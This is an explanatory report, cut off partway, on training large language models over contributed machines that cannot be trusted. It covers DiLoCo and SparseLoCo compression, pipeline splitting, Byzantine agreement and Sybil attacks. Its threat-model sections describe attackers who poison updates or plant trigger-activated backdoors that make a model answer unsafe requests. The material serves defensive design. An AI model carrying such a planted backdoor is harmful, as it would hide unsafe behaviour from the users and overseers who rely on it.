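# Training an AI system on machines and software that cannot be trusted

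## What changes when the machines and the code cannot be trusted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their abilities from training. Computers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until it predicts that text well. A large training run uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months. Usually one company owns or rents all the GPUs, keeps them in a guarded building and chooses the software they run.

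In the past few years, researchers and start-ups have built a different kind of system, in which many people contribute their own processors over the internet. A contributor's machine may fail at any time, and its owner may claim payment for work that never happened, try to spoil the model, or plant something in it. The same worry applies to software, even inside the guarded building, because training runs rely on modules (libraries, data tools, ready-made weights) that outsiders made and the team may never have fully inspected. How much harm a dishonest party can do depends on where in the process it sits and what it can access from there.

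### One training step

Training repeats a single step, often more than a hundred thousand times. Each step starts with a batch, a set of text passages cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and puts out another list, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer puts out a probability for every token that could come next. The loss, which measures how badly the model did, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

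The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which has one number for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. An optimiser turns the gradient into a change. In the simplest version,

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. AdamW, an optimiser in wide use, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each change. Then the next batch arrives and the whole thing starts over from the new parameters.

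The parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The gradient takes up another 16, and AdamW's two averages take up 64 at four bytes per number. A good gaming card has only 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so the work has to be split across several cards. If some of those cards are in machines that can't be trusted, a false gradient is hard to spot, because one made up with a little care looks much like a correctly computed one. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a false gradient that gets through affects every later step.

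### Two ways to split the work

Under data parallelism, every node (one machine, or one group of machines under a single operator) holds a copy of the whole model. Each node trains on its own share of the data and sends out an update, which is a proposed change to the model's parameters. Every node then applies the average of all the updates to its copy, so the copies are identical when the next round begins. An uncompressed update contains one number for each parameter.

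*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work in such networks, calls this impractical for billion-parameter models on contributed machines, because each node has to fit the entire model. That is true of a gaming card but not of every contributor's hardware. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way over the internet, expecting each participant to bring at least eight data-centre GPUs.

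Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead. Each node holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works on machines that strangers contribute. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, the company that built the network. A trainer, which is a light computer without a GPU, sends part of the batch to a node in the first stage and gets activations back. It passes these to a node in the second stage, and so on to the last stage, which computes the loss. The trainer then visits the same nodes in reverse order, giving each one the gradient of the loss with respect to that node's output. Each node computes the gradient for its own parameters and keeps it, so only activations and their gradients pass between stages. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage and average their parameters from time to time, so the system also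 uses data parallelism within each stage.

The choice between data and pipeline parallelism affects how easily anyone notices cheating. With data parallelism, a coordinator (the party or protocol that assigns work and decides which contributions count) receives many updates to the same parameters and can compare them. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single pipeline offers nothing to compare. If a node sends a vector of zeros, the next stage computes on them and passes the result along. Real tampering would be far less obvious. Duplicate stages allow some comparison, but only if they process the same input, which means doing the work twice.

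### What an ordinary cluster takes for granted

Most training software was developed in data centers with one owner. The maintainers of PyTorch, a library that much of this software uses, state in its security policy that its distributed features are for internal communication only. Machines using these features send one another unencrypted messages, accept connections from anywhere, and run whatever work they receive without checking it, so anyone who can reach the network can run any code they like on them. The maintainers chose this design for speed. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running trained models that uses some of the same features, gives the same warning.

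An ordinary cluster assumes a single owner, private links and known code. It also assumes that failures are accidental, not deliberate. Failures are common. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model, on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs or memory caused most of these interruptions. Operators cope by keeping spare machines and frequently saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimiser's state from which the run can resume.

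That remedy suits a crash fault, in which a node stops or falls silent. A Byzantine fault can be any behaviour, including returning false results or sending different messages to different nodes. The name comes from an allegory that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Nine generals vote on whether to attack a city. Four favour attack and four favour retreat, and the ninth, a traitor, tells each side that he agrees with it, so only half the army attacks. A fault can be Byzantine without malice, as when a GPU returns wrong numbers and keeps running.

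Lamport and his colleagues proved that the loyal generals can agree only if there are more than three times as many generals in total as traitors, unless their messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Forty machines could therefore tolerate thirteen traitors. But the theorem covers agreement on which message somebody sent, not whether its content is right. A node that sends the same poisoned update to everybody does not violate the protocol, and a blockchain with perfect Byzantine agreement would record that update just as it would a good one.

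### Distant sites and strangers' machines

Reports of training "across the internet" or "across data centres" often conflate two situations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate terms for them. Distributed training uses several physically distant pools of computers that a central entity coordinates. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses pools that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect.

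For a company with five sites, distance is mostly an engineering problem. The links are slower and a whole site may lose power, but the company still hires the staff, installs the software and can enter the building when a machine goes wrong. It can do none of these things when the machines belong to strangers.

The distinction that Kryś and colleagues draw is less clear in practice, as they partly concede, because no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. They identify two forms of central control that may remain: a single server through which the copies of the model synchronise, and an organisation that tells each GPU what to do. Runs also differ in whether participants need an organiser's approval. Lidin and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as a run with whitelisted contributors, whereas theirs was permissionless, meaning that anyone could join without approval. A run with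 a strong coordinator can therefore have unknown participants, and one with hardly any coordinator can have trustworthy ones. An engineer assessing security learns more from knowing who owns the machines and who admitted them than from knowing whether the run is called decentralised.

Scientists have run computations on volunteers' computers for thirty years. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search began sending work to volunteers in January 1996, and SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, followed in 1999. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Some results were wrong, either because a volunteer's computer overheated or because the volunteer falsified them. A common defence was to send each job to at least two computers and accept the result if their answers agreed.

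Volunteer computing could tolerate this because its jobs were largely independent. A bad result spoiled only one job, which the project could send out again a week later. In training, however, each step needs the result of the step before it. Kryś and colleagues also warn against treating Folding@home's total computing power as available for AI, since training is a very different kind of workload.

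### Writing down who may cheat

A threat model is a written statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and on what assumptions. For a training run it should settle:

- what is worth protecting: the finished model, its weights, the training data, the schedule, the money
- where the attacker sits: on the network, at a node, inside the coordinator, or among the suppliers of code
- how many nodes the attacker controls, and whether they cooperate
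- what the attacker knows: the code, the current parameters, the rule for combining updates
- what the attacker can do, and what the design assumes to be impossible
- what the attacker wants

The attacker's position deserves the most attention. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) separates outsiders, who can eavesdrop on traffic or alter it, from insiders, such as compromised participants and overly curious coordinators. Encrypted links keep outsiders out but don't stop a participant who logs in properly and then sends poisoned contributions.

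*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers a group of nodes that fine-tune a language model together, each running one pipeline stage. The attacker controls a single stage somewhere in the middle and wants the final model to answer unsafe requests. The attacker starts from the same base model as everyone else and can privately prepare a corrupted copy before the run begins. This threat model is specific enough to make clear what a successful defence would establish and what it would leave open, such as whether it would stop an attacker with two stages.

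Security engineers usually classify the damage by whether it harms integrity (the model comes out as its makers intended), availability (the run keeps going and finishes) or confidentiality (nobody learns what they shouldn't). Cheaters use different methods depending on what they stand to gain.

Skipping work has the most obvious motive. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. *PoCQ* (2026) describes free-riders in this setting who upload random or repeated weights to make it look as if they took part. They get the reward, or a share in the model, without doing the computation. The other participants lose bandwidth and end up with a worse model.

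A saboteur puts effort into making the training run fail. False updates can stop the model from learning, and in a pipeline the damage from one stage spreads to the others. A saboteur can also do damage by leaving at the right moment. In Avraham and colleagues' network, some machines each average a slice of everyone's parameters, and if one of them left halfway through, its slice would not be averaged in that round. Pluralis gave this job only to its own machines.

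A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. It helps the attacker only if people adopt the model, so the attacker wants the training run to succeed. Good scores on ordinary tests are therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

In a Sybil attack, one participant registers under dozens of names and collects dozens of votes, rewards or pieces of the model, which makes the other kinds of cheating more effective. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) addresses the collection of model pieces. A participant who repeatedly joins a pipeline under new identities could collect the stages one at a time and assemble weights that the project meant to keep secret. Data parallelism doesn't keep the weights secret from participants, since every node already has the whole model.

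Training data can also leak, because gradients contain information about the text or images used to compute them. Lu and colleagues cite a method that recovered the true labels of training examples from gradients with 100 per cent accuracy. Such leaks might rule out a project that trains on hospital records, though they hardly matter for one that trains on public web pages.

| Cheat | What it harms | What the cheater gains | Kind of defence |
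|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping work | Integrity, availability | Pay or a share in the model at no cost | Scoring of contributions, replay of samples, proofs of computation, deposits |
| Sabotage by false results | Integrity, availability | A rival's failure | Robust aggregation, duplicate work, replay |
| Stalling or leaving at a bad moment | Availability | A rival's failure, or leverage over the project | Time limits, spare nodes, checkpoints |
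| Planting a backdoor | Integrity | Hidden control over a model that others use | Limits on each node's influence, replay, tests of the finished model |
| Posing as many | All three | More votes, more pay, more pieces of the model | Identity checks, deposits, admission limits |
| Stealing weights | Confidentiality | A model without the cost of training it | Split or disguised weights, sealed hardware |
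| Stealing data | Confidentiality | Private records | Encrypted aggregation, added noise, sealed hardware |
| Supplying a malicious module | All three | Control of every machine that runs it | Signed releases, isolation, restricted permissions |

An engineer can't use everything in the right-hand column at once, because some of the measures conflict. Dang and colleagues point out that encrypted aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, also prevents a filter from checking each update for poisoning.

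### What remains to be trusted

No set of defences removes the need for trust. The program that scores contributions has to run on some machine, a proof needs a verifier, and a vote needs a list of voters. Somebody also chose the starting parameters, the data and the code. A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must behave correctly for its guarantees to hold, and the first decision in any design is what to include in it.

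A run described as "permissionless" can still have a large trusted base. Avraham and colleagues use the word for their run, but each of its 330 contributor nodes had to pass the Authorizer, a single service that checked the node's machine and software, assigned it to a stage and signed the credential by which other nodes recognised it. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages, did the averaging on its own machines, and stored the checkpoints from which contributors started. The claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights is credible for the contributors but hard to believe for Pluralis, which had nodes in every stage and published the model's benchmark scores during training.

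The Authorizer checks a node only when it joins. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a node has joined, the operator has no privileged channel to confirm that it is doing the work.

Lidin and colleagues describe the peers in the network they built as "trustless", but their training run depended on a validator that scored the updates and picked which ones entered the model, on the Bittensor blockchain for coordination, and on storage from Cloudflare, a commercial internet company. Whoever controls the validator controls what the model learns from. Security can also depend on how many participants are honest. The security argument in *Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes that most are, and it weakens as that becomes less true.

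Both networks require less trust in contributors than an ordinary cluster requires in its machines, which is an achievement. But a small set of trusted components that outsiders can inspect is much better than a large set that nobody has listed. A full list would also include components that system diagrams seldom show, such as the GPU driver and PyTorch.

### Forty nodes, four of them dishonest

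Suppose a group wants to train an eight-billion-parameter model on forty nodes. Each node can send 100 megabits per second and receive 500, close to the limits of 110 and 500 that Lidin and colleagues report. Four of the nodes are dishonest.

The first case is data parallelism, in which every node holds the whole model and the four dishonest nodes supply a tenth of the updates. One uncompressed update at two bytes per parameter is 128 gigabits. Sending it takes 1,280 seconds, about 21 minutes, and receiving the averaged result takes another four minutes, even if the coordinator has a perfect connection. Lidin and colleagues cite an experiment with a model of the same size in which thirty steps took about four and a half minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, or nine seconds a step. If the nodes exchanged full updates after every step, they would sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so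 real runs compress their updates and exchange them rarely.

If the model is split into eight stages with five nodes each, a node needs only about 12 gigabytes for its parameters, gradient and optimiser, so a gaming card will do. But each piece of a batch passes through eight nodes, so a tenth of the nodes, four of the 40, can affect far more than a tenth of the work. If the trainers pick nodes at random and the four cheating nodes are in different stages, the chance that a piece meets at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If all four are in the same stage, the chance rises to 80 per cent, and they outnumber that stage's one honest node. Stage assignment is therefore a security decision, and participants who can choose their stage have an advantage.

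The threat model for this run might assume that the four nodes cooperate with one another. Under this model, they know the code, the public training data, the rule for combining updates and whatever parameters they hold. They can send any values they like, or nothing, but they cannot forge signatures or take over honest machines. The trusted base is the coordinator, the starting checkpoint, the list of data and the training software.

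The number four is itself an assumption that can easily fail. If registering a new name is free, whoever runs those four nodes can add forty more.

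## Keeping a run going over slow links and machines that drop out

Most recent training runs over the internet keep their GPUs busy by exchanging updates rarely and compressing each one. Sending full updates after every step would leave the GPUs idle almost all the time.

### Training apart between exchanges

Many of these runs build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lets each node train alone for many steps before combining the results.

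A round begins with every node holding the same parameters θ. Node r takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, using AdamW, and ends up with its own parameters θᵣ. These are the inner steps. The node then sends out the difference:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Researchers call this difference a pseudo-gradient, because an outer optimiser treats it as if it were a gradient. With R nodes, the outer step is:

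Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

m ← βm + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + βm)

Here α is a second learning rate. The momentum, m, is a running sum of past averages in which older rounds count for less, and it moves the model further in directions that several rounds have in common. When Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) removed the momentum from DiLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the final loss of a 512-million-parameter model rose considerably, from 2.76 to 2.87.

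With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. A worker can consist of several machines. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later study of DiLoCo, describes the ideal worker as a group of processors connected by fast links, so that only traffic between groups crosses the slow links.

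H can't grow without limit, because each node drifts towards parameters that suit its own recent data, and averaging models that have drifted far apart can produce a poor model. Each DiLoCo message is also as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the parameters in portions while the GPUs keep computing and shortens each number to four bits. It needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of plain data parallelism.

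### Sending one value in 64

Sarfi and colleagues went further and left most of the values out. Their method, SparseLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's inner steps but replaces the shared momentum with a buffer eᵣ on each node. After its H inner steps, a node does the following:

1. It adds the new pseudo-gradient to the buffer: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ, with β = 0.95.
2. It cuts the buffer into chunks of 4,096 values and picks the k values of largest magnitude in each chunk (top-k selection).
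3. It rounds each selected value to one of four levels, so that two bits are enough to identify it (quantisation). The result is the message, Δ̂ᵣ.
4. It subtracts the message from the buffer: eᵣ ← eᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ. Whatever it did not send stays there for later rounds (error feedback).
5. It averages the messages from all nodes and applies the average: θ ← θ − α × (Δ̂₁ + … + Δ̂_R) / R.

For example, a node might have a chunk of four values, 5, −1, 2 and 0.5, and be allowed to send one. Ignoring the rounding, it sends the 5 and keeps 0, −1, 2 and 0.5 in its buffer. If the next pseudo-gradient is 1, −1, 2 and 0.5, the buffer becomes 1, −1.95, 3.9 and 0.975. The node then sends the 3.9, which includes 1.9 of the 2 it held back a round earlier. A small but steady change therefore still reaches the shared model, but late.

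The buffer serves much the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, since both accumulate past changes. Simply adding top-k selection to DiLoCo gives poor results, and Sarfi and colleagues suspect this is because the momentum keeps repeating the few large values that are selected until they dominate. With the buffer replacing momentum, a 512-million-parameter model on eight nodes reached a loss of 2.70 while each node sent 3.12 per cent of its values every 15 steps. DiLoCo reached 2.76, and ordinary training with an exchange after every step reached 2.69. Each message took up 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo.

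The method is sensitive to small changes. Picking the same number of values at random raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98, and rounding to one bit instead of two ruined the model, with a loss of 4.79.

Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained with SparseLoCo, used k = 64. Each position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096, and each value takes two more. A chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, it would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits at 32 bits per parameter, which is about 146 times as many. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take about 73 times as many.

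### The same forty nodes with smaller messages

For the group's eight-billion-parameter model, a full update at 32 bits per parameter is 256 gigabits. A node needs about 43 minutes to upload it at 100 megabits per second, twice as long as at 16 bits per parameter. The compressed update is 1.75 gigabits and takes 17.5 seconds to upload. The node then downloads the other 39 updates, which total 68 gigabits and take about 137 seconds at 500 megabits per second.

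Each round includes two and a half minutes of waiting. Thirty inner steps take four and a half minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, so the GPUs would work 64 per cent of the time. With 120 inner steps, they would work 87 per cent of the time, but quality would fall somewhat.

Downloads now take most of the time, and that time grows with the number of nodes. A coordinator could average the updates and send out one result, but different nodes select different positions, so the average has far fewer zeros than any single update. Downloading the full average at 16 bits per parameter would take 256 seconds. Collecting the individual updates is faster for up to about 74 nodes. It also lets every node do the averaging itself, so the nodes don't have to trust the coordinator's arithmetic.

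### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues published their account of the run in March 2026. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each participant had eight B200s, a recent data-centre GPU from Nvidia. In each round, participants had a fixed 20 minutes to run 30 inner steps, then took an average of 70 seconds to compress, exchange and apply the updates. The GPUs were therefore computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The last checkpoint is numbered 6,190, and that many 21-minute rounds take about three months.

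The link speeds in the paper don't fit these timings. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. One compressed update of this model is about 15.9 gigabits, which takes 145 seconds to upload at that limit, and downloading 19 others takes another ten minutes. Even with a perfect encoding of the positions, the upload alone would take 97 seconds. The paper also reports 12 seconds of communication for an eight-billion-parameter run with 15 participants, but by the same calculation it should take about 65.

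If the limits are in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast, the upload takes 18 seconds and the downloads take 76, or 64 in a round with 17 contributors. That is close to the reported 70 seconds. The most likely explanation is an error in the units, in which case the participants had links of roughly one gigabit per second up and four down, which are common in data centres and rare in homes. If the links really were as slow as the paper states, utilisation would have been about 62 per cent.

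The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta trained in its own data centres, scored 63.1, and K2-Chat, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster, scored 67.9. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, Covenant-72B scored 26.3, ahead of Llama 2 at 10.7 and K2-Chat at 19.1. On BBH, which tests reasoning, it scored 55.0, behind Llama 2 at 63.2 and K2-Chat at 69.8. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it dates from 2023, so a model roughly equal to it is years behind the best models of 2026.

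These scores are weak evidence about the training method. A short final phase on about 14 billion tokens raised the base model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, a gain larger than the gap between Covenant's and Meta's chat models. Nobody has trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster. Sarfi and colleagues say that such a comparison would be too expensive to be practical. Sarfi works at Covenant AI, the company behind SparseLoCo.

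### Other runs, and who was in them

Prime Intellect claimed that INTELLECT-1 was the first model of ten billion parameters to be trained in a distributed way, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Lidin and colleagues report that up to about 14 nodes trained for 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing for 82 per cent of the time.

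Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model trained over Psyche, a network from the AI company Nous Research. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes how nodes compress the messages they send. Each node transforms its momentum into frequency components, much as image compression does, and sends only the positions and signs of selected components. Leaving out the magnitudes made the messages more than three times smaller and, by the company's account, lost practically no useful information.

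Pluralis's 2026 run, Pluralis-8B, split the model into seven pipeline stages. Activations cross between stages on every pass, and synchronising less often does not reduce this traffic. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives an example in which a single 67-megabyte activation takes five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, or about three minutes for a forward pass through 32 layers. Pluralis redesigned the model so that activations stay within a small shared subspace. A node can then send a hundredth as many numbers, and the receiver can rebuild the rest.

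| Run | Who was admitted | Parameters | What the nodes exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Participants on an approved list | 10 billion | Pseudo-gradients, every 100 steps |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | Probably an approved list | 40 billion | Signs and positions of selected momentum components |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | Anyone; a validator chose at most 20 updates per round | 72 billion | The largest 1.56 per cent of values, every 30 steps |
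| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | Anyone whose machine passed the Authorizer's checks | 8.6 billion | Compressed activations on every pass, a fraction of the parameters every 20 steps |

Consilience probably had only approved participants. This is uncertain because it rests on a broad claim by Lidin and colleagues that all earlier globally distributed models did. They overlook Pluralis's open run of September 2025, in which, by Snewin's account, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

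Letting anyone join a run also doesn't show who supplies most of the computing power. Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 contributor nodes of Pluralis-8B as working "alongside a small set of operator nodes". But a May 2026 snapshot of the dashboard Pluralis kept during the run attributes 92 per cent of the computing power to the company and 8 per cent to contributors. The contributors' share may have grown afterwards, since the averages in the paper imply a larger pool than the snapshot does. Still, the run is better evidence that a network can make use of strangers' machines than that those machines could train a model without the company's.

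Pluralis-8B's efficiency figure looks worse than Covenant's partly because the two figures measure different things. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per second for each teraflop per second of its GPUs' rated speed, 63 per cent of what a machine with eight H100 GPUs achieves. Covenant's 94.5 per cent is the share of time its GPUs were busy, regardless of how efficiently they worked. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz claims the largest run of all, with a 100-billion-parameter model trained across 16 pipeline stages at about 65 per cent of data-centre speed. But Cruz describes an early pretraining run, whereas Covenant-72B is a finished model.

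*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that divides the model in another way. It trained a two-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, on 16 separate GPUs connected over the internet.

### The price of adding nodes

More nodes bring more computing power, but the model gets less out of each token. Sarfi and colleagues trained the same 512-million-parameter model with 8, 16 and 32 nodes, exchanging updates every 50 steps. Their final losses, where lower is better, were:

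| Method | Values sent | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step (AdamW) | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo | 25% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.02 |

Covenant-72B used the 1.56 per cent setting, which does worse than DiLoCo at every size in this experiment. SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo at every size only when it sends several times as much data as it does at that setting. With 32 nodes, the gap between losses of 2.69 and 3.00 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls from 6.8 to 5.0 per cent.

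That probably overstates the damage to Covenant-72B, which is far larger and exchanged updates every 30 steps instead of 50. Larger models seem to suffer less. In a test with two billion parameters and 16 nodes, again with 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo at 6.25 per cent came to 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training. We can only guess whether the gap keeps closing at 72 billion parameters, and the forty-node group would exceed the largest node count in the table.

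### Nodes that leave and nodes that arrive late

When every node holds the whole model, a dropout does little harm. The others average the updates that arrived, and the run loses one node's work for one round. Covenant-72B also had some spare updates that could make up for missing ones. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. Not all of the rest were usable, because some had failed the checks of Gauntlet, the run's scoring system.

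A new node needs the current parameters, which in the forty-node example are 128 gigabits and take just over four minutes to download. If it starts from an older checkpoint, it can apply the updates it missed, but each missed round adds 70 gigabits. Once it has missed two rounds, downloading a fresh checkpoint is quicker. SparseLoCo nodes never exchange their optimiser averages or buffers, so a new node has to build up its own.

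Pipelines are more fragile, because training stops if any stage loses all its nodes. Suppose that each of the forty nodes is offline a tenth of the time, independently of the others. With eight stages of five nodes, at least one stage is empty 0.008 per cent of the time. With only two nodes in each of the eight stages, that rises to nearly 8 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that nodes fail independently. One cloud provider's outage can take down several nodes together, and dishonest operators can arrange to leave at the same moment.

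Losing a node halfway through an average does subtler damage, because the copies of the stage stop matching. Snewin reports that in Pluralis's 2025 run, each surviving node applied its own version of the slice that the lost node was averaging, while a node that arrived too late for the round took a step from out-of-date parameters. The next round then averaged mismatched models. Such failures were so common that some nodes could average with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let the run continue and averaged some of the parameters themselves every five steps to bring the copies closer together again.

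For the 2026 run, Avraham and colleagues made joining slower and more careful. A contributor downloads a checkpoint and waits for a moment when no averaging is happening. If its copy is more than three steps old, it spends 400 steps receiving averaged parameters without contributing any. It then processes real data for another 100 steps to warm up its optimiser, with its parameters still excluded from the average, before becoming a full member. The network handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures this way. In tests with a smaller model, training suffered once fewer than about 85 per cent of nodes took part in the averaging, and recovered after the failing nodes were gone.

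Each worker's software is supposed to shut the worker down when it detects a failure, such as invalid numbers in its gradients or two missed averaging rounds out of the last three. This is a sensible rule for crash faults, since Pluralis can't access a contributor's machine. It doesn't protect against Byzantine faults, because a dishonest operator can delete the rule.

Checkpoints remain necessary for the failures that spares can't cover. John Young's 1974 approximation gives the best interval between them as √(2CM), where C is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between failures that force a restart. If saving takes one minute and such a failure comes every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes. A network that can lose single machines without restarting has a much larger M, so it can save less often. In a pipeline, the stages advance at their own pace and have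 no common step number, so in the 2025 run Pluralis saved them all by clock time rather than by step.

When some machines may be hostile, the group also needs to keep older checkpoints. The latest checkpoint is the best one to restore after a crash, but after a poisoned update it contains the poison. If nobody notices for a week, the group needs a checkpoint that is more than a week old.

### Messages over links that nobody controls

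Encryption stops outsiders from reading traffic, and a digital signature lets the recipient detect any change to a message. The sender computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signed message should include the name of the run, the round number and the sender's identity. Otherwise an attacker could record a valid update and submit it again in a later round.

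For large files, nodes usually sign a content hash, a short number computed from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A node can therefore download a checkpoint from an untrusted server and check its hash against the signed one. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the starting model of a community training project, comes with content hashes, but they are in the same repository as the weights, so an intruder who could replace the weights there could also replace the hashes. Anyone can still check the weights by regenerating them from the published random seed.

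A hash can prove that a file is the one somebody published, but not that the published description of it is correct. Crowd-v1's description, for example, gives its size as both 657 million and 502 million parameters. The larger number follows from the architecture it lists, and the smaller one fits the stated file sizes.

Signatures don't stop a participant from signing two different updates for the same round and sending one to each half of the nodes. Each half would then compute a different average, and the copies of the model would diverge. Nodes can prevent this by comparing hashes of the updates before applying them. Two conflicting updates signed by the same participant for the same round prove that the participant cheated, and the nodes can drop both.

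Without signatures there is no such proof, which is why agreement among Lamport's generals takes at least 3f + 1 nodes when f of them are cheats. Suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C, and one is a cheat. A sends a value to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. If B received 1 and C reports 0, B can't tell whether A sent different values or C is misreporting what an honest A sent. B must accept the 1 if A is honest, and because it can't rule that out, it must accept the 1 whenever it sees these messages. By the same reasoning, C must accept the 0 if it received 0 and B reports 1. So when A is the cheat and sends 1 to B and 0 to C, B and C disagree.

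Adding a fourth node, D, resolves this. B, C and D compare what A sent them and take the majority, so two true reports outnumber one false one. The same pattern holds for larger groups, because any 3f nodes can be divided into three blocs of f that correspond to A, B and C.

Signatures remove this limit only if messages arrive within a known time. On the internet, a silent node looks like a slow one, so a group of n nodes, of which up to f may cheat, can't wait for more than n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f members. Unless that number exceeds f, the shared members could all be cheats who backed one decision in one set and the opposite in the other. So n must again be at least 3f + 1. With forty nodes and thirteen cheats, each set has 27 members and any two share at least 14, one more than the number of cheats. A pipeline stage with five nodes can tolerate only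 one cheat.

Few training networks run such a protocol among their GPU nodes. Covenant-72B and the network from Nous Research both coordinate through a blockchain, which for Nous is Solana. Pluralis keeps its records in a distributed hash table, a directory that the nodes store jointly. Each worker publishes there the number of samples it has processed, and the stage takes a step when the total reaches 2,048. A worker's count also sets its weight in the average. Unless something checks the count, a worker can gain influence over the model by overstating it, without forging any messages.

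### Services that everyone still depends on

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Even the distributed parts of Pluralis' system became bottlenecks. In the 2025 run, all nodes found one another through the same hash table, until the traffic forced Pluralis to give each stage its own. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter test in September 2026 that removed another bottleneck by sending activations directly between nodes instead of through central trainers.

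Shared storage is the hardest of these services to give up, because home connections are slow at sending the same file to 39 other nodes. Without it, Covenant's participants would each have had to upload their update up to 19 times. With commercial storage, they upload it once and the provider distributes it. Signed hashes prevent the provider from altering an update unnoticed, but not from losing it or closing the account. The forty nodes could guard against this by storing every update with two providers, which would add 17.5 seconds of uploading per node each round.

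## Admitting, scoring and paying unknown participants

A signature shows which key signed an update, but not how many people control the keys. Anyone with a laptop can generate thousands of keys in a few seconds. A network that lets each key vote, pays it or includes its updates in the average therefore needs rules for who may register a key, and at what price.

### The Sybil attack

The forty-node group has 36 honest nodes and four dishonest ones. Suppose registration is free, and the people behind the four register 40 more names. The network now appears to have 80 nodes, of which 44, or 55 per cent, are dishonest. With only 14 extra names, 18 of 54 nodes would be dishonest, which is already too many for Byzantine agreement, and 33 extra names would give the attackers a majority. They don't need to buy any GPUs, because they can send messages under all the new names from the same four machines.

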